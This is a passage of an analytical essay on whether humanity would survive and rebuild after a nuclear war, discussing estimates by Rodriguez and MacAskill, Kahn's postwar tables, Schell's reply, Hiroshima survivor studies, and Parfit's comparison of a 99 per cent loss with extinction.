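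Her other main point is that survivors would live in many scattered groups, and humanity would die out only if every group did. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99 to the power 800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same 99 per cent risk for each, the chance is 45 per cent.

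As Rodriguez acknowledges, this calculation is too optimistic if the groups face the same dangers, as they would in a nuclear winter. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the cold is severe enough to kill every group, extinction is at least 10 per cent likely, however many groups there are. She replies that no catastrophe would hit the whole world equally, and nuclear winter would indeed be milder in much of the southern hemisphere. She estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. On the famine estimates, even the largest war would leave over a billion people alive, so she has a strong case that the species would survive.

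### How long rebuilding would take

In a companion essay, Rodriguez asks whether the survivors' descendants would regain industrial technology. She deliberately assumes a bad start, in which people have lost both industry and farming and live by hunting and gathering. They would have to repeat the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

She expects farming to return within years wherever the climate allows it. People in several parts of the world independently began farming after the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago, so starting to farm does not seem to require rare luck.

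The industrial revolution is harder to judge because it happened only once, in Britain, and then spread. We can't tell from one case whether it was almost inevitable or very lucky. Some historians think ancient Rome came close to industrialising. Others point to China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127), which had blast furnaces, the magnetic compass and water-powered textile machines. Still others believe Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, colonies, high wages and a culture that favoured invention.

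Rodriguez quantifies this uncertainty by assuming that industrialisation has the same chance of happening every year. Her best guess is that it takes 10,000 years on average after farming begins, with a 90 per cent range from 500 to 30,000 years. Her pessimistic case assumes that only one in ten reruns of history would have industrialised as soon as Britain did, which gives an average of 90,000 years.

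She then estimates how much faster or slower the process would go the second time. A figure of 2 means twice as fast.

| Difference from the first time | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but leftover goods and metal | 0.5–1.5 |
| Books and surviving examples of technology | 1.1–2 |
| Faster population growth, thanks to hygiene and simple medicine | 1.1–3 |
| Surviving institutions and values, such as the scientific method | 5–10 |
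| Hostility to technology | 0.9–1 |
| All multiplied together | about 3–90 |

Dividing her averages by these factors gives 100 to 3,700 years on her best guess and 1,000 to 33,000 on her pessimistic one. Most of the reduction comes from institutions and values, an estimate she calls very speculative. The lower end of her range therefore assumes that survivors still know how to do science after forgetting how to farm. Without the factor for institutions and values, the others multiply to between 0.5 and 9, so rebuilding could take from about 1,100 to 18,000 years even on her best guess.

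Finally, she estimates the odds that people would rebuild before some natural disaster wiped them out. If rebuilding takes *T* years on average and natural extinction takes *E* years on average, and each has the same chance of happening every year, the chance that rebuilding comes first is

*E* / (*E* + *T*)

Rodriguez takes *E* to be 870,000 years, based on the long survival of the genus *Homo*. She estimates a 97 per cent chance (870,000 / 900,000) that humanity would regain a technological civilisation if rebuilding takes 30,000 years, and a 99.99 per cent chance if it takes about 110 years.

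The result depends heavily on *E*. If *E* is 14,000 years, based on the shorter record of *Homo sapiens*, the odds fall to between 32 and 99 per cent. The 32 per cent figure is too pessimistic because it treats an upper limit on the yearly risk as the best estimate.

A deeper problem is that the calculation counts only extinction as failure. It assumes that rebuilding has some chance of happening every year, which makes it certain eventually as long as people survive. This leaves out the possibility that people live on for a million years as farmers because something they need for rebuilding is gone. The calculation also covers only natural dangers, so a second nuclear war or an engineered disease would lower the odds of recovery.

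Rodriguez wrote the work between October 2019 and April 2020 and published it more than two years later, warning that parts were probably substantially wrong. By then she thought permanent stagnation somewhat more likely than she had when writing it, mainly because severe global warming might make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years. Her odds are best read as estimates of how likely natural disasters are to leave survivors enough time to rebuild.

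### MacAskill's use of the Black Death and Hiroshima

MacAskill argues more directly from past catastrophes. A Happier World, a video series that summarises the book, presents the plague as having done little to hold back European technology or economic development. It also describes how, within days of the bombing of Hiroshima, a bank reopened, some trains ran and water pumps worked.

MacAskill is more careful in the notes to What We Owe The Future, where he explains that he chose "examples of strikingly speedy recovery" to show how resilient people can be. Cases chosen for their speed cannot show how quickly places usually recover. Some of the restored services had been outside the blast area. The bank had lost most of its account records in the fire and paid out money on trust. Large parts of the city were still in ruins years later.

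MacAskill also considers a catastrophe that kills 99 per cent of people. It would leave about 80 million, roughly the world's population in 2500 BC, and humanity built everything since then from a population of that size. The notes include an objection from the researcher Matthew van der Merwe that a small population is different from one that has suddenly become small. MacAskill illustrates this with his own body weight, since 20 kilograms was healthy for him at age six but would kill him now.

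The strongest part of the case for recovery is what survivors would inherit. Two billion people in developing countries live on small farms, and the few countries that have no alliance with a nuclear power have at least 230,000 libraries. Survivors could also melt down scrap metal and study broken machines. None of this was available in 2500 BC, and most of the argument does not depend on recovery from the Black Death or Hiroshima.

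### The rungless ladder

Kemp writes that the future of collapse looks "far grimmer than the past". He calls one chapter of *Goliath's Curse* "The Rungless Ladder", after a ladder whose rungs fall away behind the climber. Someone who slips near the bottom lands safely, but someone who slips near the top falls far and cannot climb back. When Roman rule ended in Britain, most people already worked on the land. In rich countries today few people farm, and those who do rely on fuel, fertiliser and machines that others make.

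The first obstacle to rebuilding is the loss of skills. Small populations can lose techniques because most learners are slightly worse than their teachers, and a small group has few exceptional learners to offset the decline. After rising seas cut Tasmania off from the rest of Australia, its people gradually lost their bone tools and stopped eating fish. Islanders in Vanuatu forgot how to build seagoing canoes. Europeans could see Roman concrete buildings for centuries without knowing how to make concrete as durable.

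Rodriguez answers that none of these societies had today's libraries. She counts 2.6 million worldwide, about 80,000 of them in countries with very dry regions where books might last for centuries. This is a good answer for knowledge such as germ theory or crop rotation, but a weaker one for skills that people learn by practice, such as surgery or precise metalwork, which she concedes books could not easily teach. Leftover objects would help in some cases. The first accurate metal screws took 200 to 300 years to develop, but a survivor who found one could use it to cut many more.

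Rebuilding would also take energy. Britain industrialised on coal that miners could reach with simple tools, and later generations have burned much of the easiest coal, so it matters how much remains near the surface. The notes to *What We Owe the Future* put the energy in the world's surface coal reserves in 2010 at 7,800 exajoules, slightly more than the 7,400 that people took from all fossil fuels between 1800 and 1980. Rodriguez adds that one surface mine in Wyoming produced about 100 million tonnes in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850.

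On these figures, survivors would have enough coal to rebuild once. But the coal is unevenly spread, and people without railways could not move it far. Surface reserves also shrink as mining continues, so the argument weakens with time. Survivors could also use charcoal and water power. Brazil industrialised mainly on hydropower, oil and gas, though with equipment and knowledge from countries that had used coal.

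### A second disaster

Rebuilding would take long enough for something else to go wrong. Kemp puts the average lifespan of a state at 326 years. Most states ended without a wider collapse, but if rebuilding took 1,000 years, several states would rise and fall in succession before it was complete. The survivors might also inherit unused nuclear weapons, about half of the arsenals if the National Academies are right about how countries would fight.

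MacAskill's notes explain why one collapse should make people expect another. Suppose a forecaster thinks it 90 per cent likely that civilisation is sturdy, with a 1 per cent chance of collapse in a century, and 10 per cent likely that it is fragile, with a 40 per cent chance. The overall chance of collapse is then about 5 per cent:

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.049

If a collapse happens, the probability that civilisation is fragile rises from 10 per cent to 0.04 / 0.049, or about 82 per cent. The chance of a second collapse, once people have regained today's technology, is then about 33 per cent. MacAskill chose the numbers for illustration and says that more realistic ones would produce a smaller rise. But the probability would still rise for anyone who was unsure beforehand how fragile civilisation was.

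Repeated collapses would also use up resources. Rodriguez thinks there are enough for people to rebuild once or even a few times, but is much less sure that they could do so many times. If a recovery ended in another nuclear war, the survivors would have less coal and more depleted mines than survivors of the first war had.

### Would democracy and humane values return?

Haydn Belfield, who reviewed the research in a chapter of the book *How Worlds Collapse*, concluded in a comment on the summary by A Happier World that extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely, but that neither can be ruled out. Belfield considers it more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world, since they might be much worse than today's.

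The philosopher Nick Beckstead argues that a global catastrophe could stall or reverse social progress, especially if it struck the places that had contributed most to that progress, and could shift power from open societies to authoritarian ones. MacAskill thinks that today's level of democracy owes a good deal to luck, so a rebuilt world would probably be less democratic. He also expects people after a catastrophe to be less cooperative and trusting, and less concerned for strangers.

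An essayist writing in 2025 thinks this is too hasty, since democracies might survive disproportionately well. Crop models partly support this, since Australia and New Zealand would suffer less from nuclear winter than most countries. But a war between NATO and Russia would also destroy many of the world's democracies, and a country that had to turn away millions of refugees might not remain liberal.

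The essayist also used an AI model to list 74 major civilisations and judge how democratic each was, then checked the borderline cases by hand. Democracy seems to have arisen independently about four times: in Greece, India, among the Iroquois of North America, and in Tlaxcala, in what is now Mexico. If a few dozen separate societies survived, at least one would probably develop some democratic institutions. The essayist calls this weak evidence. A society with some democratic institutions may also still keep slaves, as Athens did. Industrialisation may encourage democracy wherever it happens, in which case a society that rebuilt its industry would tend to become democratic again.

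The Black Death does not settle whether a society becomes freer after a catastrophe, since English peasants gained freedom after it and Egyptian peasants did not. The essayist is unsure what values a recovered world would have in general, but expects it to be somewhat less democratic than today's world, because today's is unusually democratic by historical standards.

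## If humanity survives, is the outcome tolerable?

Even if some people survived the worst nuclear war and their descendants rebuilt, as Rodriguez and MacAskill think likely, it is unclear whether the survivors could reasonably accept the result. The American strategist Herman Kahn argued in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) that most of them could, and much of the later debate responds to him.

### Would the survivors envy the dead?

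Kahn, a physicist by training, worked at RAND, as Hirshleifer had. He wanted to refute the belief that an all-out war would annihilate both sides whatever anyone did. In *How Many Can Be Saved*, Kahn (1959) granted that such a war would be "in some ways an unprecedented catastrophe" but argued that the catastrophe would still be limited, and that its limits might depend sharply on preparations. He thought Americans could preserve "a reasonable semblance of our prewar society" with military and civil defences that the country could afford.

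*On Thermonuclear War* grew out of twelve hours of lectures at Princeton. One of its chapters is called "Will the Survivors Envy the Dead?", and its best-known table, "Tragic but Distinguishable Postwar States", lists possible outcomes for the United States:

| Americans killed | Years for the economy to recuperate |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
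| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

The country then had about 180 million people, so the last row describes the death of almost nine in ten. Kahn argued that these outcomes differ enormously and that a government should care which one occurs. According to *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), a collection of extracts from his books, Kahn thought the public of the early 1950s could hardly tell a war that killed 2 million people from one that killed 100 million.

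The years in the table are rough judgements. Kahn drew part of his confidence from the Soviet Union, which regained its pre-war wealth within about six years of the Second World War. The Germans had occupied an area with 40 per cent of its people and industry, and the war had destroyed a third of its wealth. This is a fair precedent for the upper rows of the table but a poor one for the lower rows, because the Soviet government still held the other 60 per cent of its people and industry, and its allies were sending it supplies.

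Kahn concluded that, with adequate preparations, a nuclear war would still allow "normal and happy lives for the majority of survivors and their descendants", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher*. In peacetime, about 4 per cent of children were born with serious defects. Kahn argued that people who had never known such defects would find our world intolerable, yet parents in it still have children and mostly lead contented lives. He expected survivors to adapt in the same way to a somewhat higher rate.

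Fallout contains radioactive strontium, which lodges in bone and can cause cancer decades later. Christianity Today recounts that Kahn proposed grading food from A to E by how much strontium it contained. Pregnant women and children would get grade A, people over forty could eat grade D, and grade E would go to animals. He reasoned that older people would probably die of something else before a cancer developed.

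Kahn was right that people adapt to dangers they once thought unbearable, but his conclusion depends on preparations that the United States never made, such as underground factories and caverns where New Yorkers could shelter. Ghamari-Tabrizi, who wrote a book about Kahn, finds these plans far-fetched.

Kahn's claim also covers only "the majority of survivors". If 80 million of 180 million Americans died, 100 million would survive, and a bare majority of them would be just over 50 million. The claim could then be true even if only about 28 per cent of the pre-war population went on to have normal and happy lives.

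### Schell's reply

Jonathan Schell, a writer for The New Yorker, rejected this way of reasoning in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), partly on practical grounds. Like Kemp after him, he argued that survivors could not simply return to an earlier way of life, since nobody could suddenly set up a medieval economy in the ruins of a modern country.

Schell's main argument was moral. He wrote that a nuclear war that ended humanity would kill everyone alive and also prevent all later generations from being born, which he called the second death. He admitted that nobody could show that a war would cause extinction. But because the loss would be limitless and irreparable, he thought people had no right to gamble and should treat the possibility as though it were a certainty.

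Kahn answered in a book published after his death in 1983. In *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues* (Kahn, 1984), he lists claims he wanted to remove from the debate at the outset as "irrelevant, impractical, inaccurate, or foolish". The first is that we must halt the arms race to redeem mankind, an idea he said Schell had popularised.

Kahn and Schell were mostly answering different questions. Kahn wanted to know how people would live after a war that left many millions alive, while Schell's strongest argument concerns a war that leaves nobody. Schell's rule also gives little guidance if every available policy carries some risk of extinction, as Kahn believed both disarmament and an unrestrained arms race did. But Schell identified a loss that Kahn's table of deaths and years of recuperation leaves out, the people who would never be born.

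### The survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki

Neither writer could point to survivors of a general nuclear war. The nearest evidence comes from the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 75 survivors in Hiroshima in 1962 for his book *Death in Life*. One of them, a Protestant minister, recalled thinking that everyone was dead and that this was the end of Hiroshima, of Japan and of humankind.

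Harwell summarises findings by Lifton and Japanese researchers. Lifton described "death guilt", survivors' feeling that they had lived because others had died. The Japanese researcher Ishida described survivors who condemned themselves for what they had done in the first hours. A survey conducted between 1949 and 1952 found that survivors had recovered quickly from the first mental shock. But many of those closest to the explosion fell ill with radiation sickness one to three weeks later and again feared for their lives.

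Their fears lasted for decades. Ten to twenty years after the bombing, survivors had more neurotic and stress-related complaints than a comparison group. They worried about delayed illness, their children's health and losing the ability to work. People who had not been in the city discriminated against survivors, especially those with thick burn scars.

Some of these worries were justified. Leukaemia cases appeared within a year or so and peaked between 1950 and 1953. Other cancers, including thyroid, breast and lung cancer, became more common after ten to fifteen years. Some children whose mothers had been in the cities during early pregnancy had abnormally small heads and other developmental problems. But the survivors' fears of genetic damage to children conceived later have so far proved unfounded.

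Radiation shortened the lives of atomic bomb survivors by less than many people assume. John Cologne and Dale Preston calculated in *The Lancet* in 2000 that the median loss of life was about four months among survivors who had received any measurable dose. Among the few who received at least one gray, enough to cause radiation sickness, it was 2.6 years. These figures leave out everyone who died before 1950.

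This evidence partly supports Kahn. Most people who survived the first few years lived nearly as long as other Japanese, and many worked and raised families. But it is harder to call life "normal" for those who spent decades afraid of their blood tests. Lifton's interviews cannot show how common such feelings were, because he chose more than half of his subjects for their prominence in the city's response to the bomb and had no comparison group. However, the survey with a comparison group also found distress, so the way he chose his subjects does not fully explain it.

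Hiroshima and Nagasaki are also a favourable case because help came from undamaged places. Even so, about a fifth of the injured people who left Nagasaki for neighbouring towns and hospitals died within two months.

### Three standards for one war

Asking whether survivors would envy the dead sets a very low standard, because a life can be better than death and still be worse than anyone should have to accept. The outcome can be judged by at least three more useful standards: how well a typical survivor lives, how much those who died lost, and how humanity fares in the long term.

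Their verdicts differ widely on a war that American officials described in 1959. Time's *The Atom Facts of Attack* reports that the officials told a congressional subcommittee that a "moderate" attack, with 263 bombs on 70 cities and 154 military bases, would kill 23 million Americans outright and fatally injure another 25.9 million. The total of 48.9 million was more than a quarter of the population. Kahn's table estimates that the economy would take 20 to 50 years to recover from a loss of that size. Suppose that he was right, that the fighting stopped after this one attack, and that few people died elsewhere.

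A survivor who was thirty at the time of the attack would be between fifty and eighty when the economy recovered. A survivor's child born ten years after the attack might live as an adult in a country as rich as it had been before the war. Kahn's phrase "survivors and their descendants" covers both, although their prospects are very different. Poverty alone would not make the survivor's life intolerable, since most people in history have been much poorer than Americans were in 1959 and have valued their lives, but grief, illness and fear of further attacks might. *The Effects of Nuclear War* concludes that the effects nobody can calculate in advance are at least as important as those that analysts try to measure. It is therefore uncertain whether the outcome would be tolerable. After some terrible years, it could be bearable for many people if they had enough food and social order held.

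Economic recovery does not make the outcome more tolerable for the people who died in the attack. If each would otherwise have lived another forty years, they lost almost two billion years of life in total. A recovery would restore none of it, whether it took 20 years or five.

The same war would hardly matter to the long-term future of humanity. It would kill 1.6 per cent of the world's three billion people, roughly as many as the world was then adding each year. Bostrom took this view of past disasters in a 2002 paper on threats to humanity's existence, writing that the world wars and the Black Death, though tragic for the people caught up in them, were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He may be right about humanity's survival and long-term growth, but a war could also leave the world less democratic for a long time.

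The argument from past catastrophes is strongest if we judge the outcome by humanity's future and weakest if we judge it by what happened to the people who died. People who say that "we" came through the Black Death usually mean a species or a civilisation, which leaves out everyone the plague killed.

### Why gains to survivors do not compensate the dead

A person can sensibly accept a painful operation for better health later, because the same person has the pain and enjoys the health. The philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians wrongly extend this reasoning to a whole society when they add up everyone's gains and losses. Utilitarianism, he wrote, "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Philosophers call this point the separateness of persons.

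Suppose a village has 100 people who each earn 10 coins a year, or 1,000 in total. Plague kills 40 of them, and the income of each survivor rises by three-quarters to 17.5 coins, so the village now earns 1,050. Both average and total income have risen, so anyone who judges by income will count the plague as a gain. But compensating people means making up their loss to them, and the higher wages went to the survivors, so none of the 40 who died were compensated.

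Reporting the distribution of income could correct a misleading average, but no statistic about the survivors' incomes could account for the losses of the dead. That is also true of the Jews whom townspeople murdered during the epidemic, however much wages later rose in those towns.

Defenders of adding up gains and losses can reply that governments routinely trade lives against benefits, as when they build a motorway knowing that some people will die on it. But nearly everyone who bears the risk of a motorway also stands to gain from it, so each person could reasonably agree to it in advance. The separateness of persons permits policies that cost lives only if they have a justification that each person at risk could accept.

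A decision to risk nuclear war is much harder to justify in this way. Kahn reported asking many Americans how many American deaths they would accept to defend Western Europe. After about fifteen minutes of discussion, most gave a figure between 10 and 60 million. They were accepting deaths on behalf of other people, including children and people who disagreed with the policy. Kahn saw this difficulty in the case of neutral countries, observing in a passage that Wohlstetter reprints that perhaps two-thirds of the world's people "do not feel it is their quarrel but feel it is their world".

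Nobody chose the Black Death, so nobody had to justify it, and a historian can welcome the freedom that English peasants gained after it without approving of the epidemic. But governments choose to run the risk of nuclear war. Someone who cites the same gains to show that such a war would be tolerable is using them to help justify that risk, so the argument also has to weigh the deaths.

### Peace, a 99 per cent loss and extinction

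At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nearly everyone agrees that peace is the best and extinction the worst. Parfit asked which difference is greater, the one between peace and the 99 per cent war or the one between the 99 per cent war and extinction.

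Parfit expected most people to think that the difference between peace and a war that kills 99 per cent of people is greater than the difference between that war and one that kills everyone. He thought the second difference was very much greater. The Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If people do not destroy themselves, nearly all of human history may lie ahead. Parfit thought this would matter to utilitarians, who care about the total of future happiness, and also to people who care most about science, art and progress towards justice.

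The disagreement is about whether the loss of future lives counts. With eight billion people alive, the 99 per cent war kills 7.92 billion, and extinction kills 80 million more. If only the deaths of living people matter, the step from peace to the 99 per cent war is 99 times as bad as the step from there to extinction. Bostrom estimates, conservatively in his view, that humanity's future could contain at least 10^16 lives. If future lives count equally, extinction means the loss of over a million times as many lives as the 99 per cent war.

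In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and extinction. They had changed "a nuclear war" to "a catastrophe" and lowered the death toll from 99 per cent so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which was greater, the difference between the first and second outcomes or the difference between the second and third. Different groups read different versions of the question. The table gives the share who chose the difference between the partial catastrophe and extinction.

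| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | – |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Most people answered as Parfit predicted. Schubert and colleagues explain this by saying that people feel strongly for the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The zebra and sterility versions were meant to weaken the feeling for victims, and in Britain each roughly doubled the share who agreed with Parfit. In America, the effect of the sterility version was not statistically significant. In a separate test, 24 of 28 people devoted to reducing the risk of extinction agreed with Parfit on the plain version of the question.

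Participants may have neglected the future, but doubts about recovery could also explain their answers. The plain question didn't specify whether humanity would recover from losing 80 per cent of its people, and someone who doubted this had good reason to find the partial catastrophe nearly as bad as extinction. The reminder about the long term also included the information that recovery was possible, so some participants may have changed their answers for that reason.

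The answers to the last version matter most for the argument from past catastrophes. Participants read that humanity would regain its original size after the catastrophe and live for a very long time without war, crime or depression. About a quarter of the British participants and a third of the Americans still judged the step from no catastrophe to the deaths of 80 per cent to be the greater one. For them, even a guaranteed recovery to a near-perfect world did not outweigh the deaths along the way.

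Many people care about both kinds of loss. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), participants most strongly endorsed three reasons why extinction would be bad: the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die.

A person can agree with Parfit that extinction would be a million times worse and still hold that no one could reasonably accept the deaths of 7.92 billion people. Parfit compared the difference between peace and a 99 per cent loss with the difference between that loss and extinction. Whether the loss is tolerable depends only on the first difference, which is the same however much worse extinction would be.

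Someone who cares only about humanity's future also has reason to find the 99 per cent war intolerable, unless recovery from it is certain. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the survivors die out or never rebuild, the expected loss on Bostrom's figure is 10^14 future lives, more than 12,000 times the number of people the war would kill. Even Rodriguez's optimistic work does not rule out a chance that large. Parfit's argument therefore does not justify dismissing a near-extinction as a mere setback.

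### What optimism and fatalism do to people's conduct

Many optimists would accept all of this but say they never claimed the outcome would be good. The Quartz essay grants that the comfort it offers "may be cold". It argues against the attitude that nothing we do matters because we are all doomed, which it calls "lazy and wrong".

Kahn had made a similar case in 1962. In a passage from *Thinking About the Unthinkable* that the Hudson Institute reprints, he warned that people who assume the worst become defeatist and prepare inadequately because preparations seem useless. He thought they would also feel pressure either to start a preventive war or to give in too easily to an enemy. On the other side of politics, Brian Martin, an Australian scientist active in the peace movement, argued in *Critique of Nuclear Extinction* (1982) that some people exaggerate the effects of nuclear war to justify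 doing nothing.

If preparation saves many lives, fatalism could kill people by discouraging it. Shelter from fallout and stores of food could save many people far from the explosions. According to an admiring essay on Kahn from the Hoover Institution, civil defence can cut casualties "by orders of magnitude", but that is far too strong a claim for people near the explosions.

There is less evidence that fatalism is common. When Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans whether humanity could do anything to reduce the risk of extinction even slightly, 92 per cent said yes. The question was about prevention, so some may still think preparations would be useless once a war began.

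Frightening people also seems to paralyse them less often than Kahn feared. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from 248 samples, with more than 27,000 participants, in *Appealing to Fear* (2015). Messages that aroused fear generally changed attitudes and behaviour as intended, and worked better when they also told people what to do. The team found no circumstances in which such messages backfired. Most of the studies dealt with ordinary dangers, such as disease, so they are only indirect evidence about nuclear war.

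Critics of the optimists worry instead that confidence in recovery makes war easier to contemplate. Scientific American's *Are We Too Afraid of Nuclear Weapons?* describes an exchange with the environmentalist Stewart Brand, who argued that humanity would recover from a nuclear war because Hiroshima and Nagasaki are now flourishing. The article also criticises the political scientist John Mueller for estimating that a bomb like Hiroshima's would "blow up" only about 1 per cent of New York City. According to an online calculator cited in the article, such a bomb over Manhattan would kill 263,000 people and injure another 512,000. The deaths alone would be about 3 per cent of the city's population, so Mueller's figure may be fair as a share of the city's area but a poor guide to the number of victims.

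Kahn's theory gives this worry some support. *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (Kahn, 1960) treats medical problems and long-term recuperation as risks that leaders might weigh in deciding whether to go to war. A leader who expects a quick recovery therefore has one less reason to avoid war. Kahn also wrote, in an extract that Wohlstetter reprints, that allies "must believe that they could survive a general war", or they would not trust American protection. Being able to survive was therefore valuable partly because it made the threat of war believable.

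Kahn and his critics agree that governments are firmer when they are confident of surviving a nuclear war. Kahn thought this firmness would deter an enemy, and that a country which expected annihilation would make dangerous concessions. But his critics think that two confident governments are more likely to let a crisis become a war. Nuclear powers have never fought a general war, so we cannot tell from history who is right.

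American fear of nuclear weapons has also caused harm. Scientific American agrees with Mueller that it drove the arms race with the Soviet Union and contributed to the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Some evidence bears on the question more directly. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, said in 2000 that learning about nuclear winter from Soviet and American scientists had been a great stimulus to act. That is one man's recollection, and he had many other reasons to want disarmament. *Public Awareness of Nuclear Winter and Implications for Escalation Control* (2023) reports an experiment Paul Ingram ran with about 3,000 people in Britain and the United States. Participants read about an imaginary Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine, and half of them first saw a short explanation of nuclear winter. Support for nuclear retaliation was 16 per cent lower among the Americans who had seen the explanation,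 and 13 per cent lower among the British.

Ingram's result suggests that expecting worse consequences makes people somewhat less willing to fight, as the critics' worry implies. But the participants were surveyed members of the public, and they were told about cold and famine. A closer test would measure whether a forecast of recovery increases people's support for retaliation.

Changing people's stated beliefs may also do little to change what they want governments to do. In one of Coleman and colleagues' experiments, 1,000 Americans said how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. Answering the same question first about a danger to one city of a million people lowered the median answer for extinction from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent. Yet when dividing limited resources between extinction risks and problems such as healthcare and homelessness,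 participants who had considered the city first gave extinction no more priority than the other participants did.
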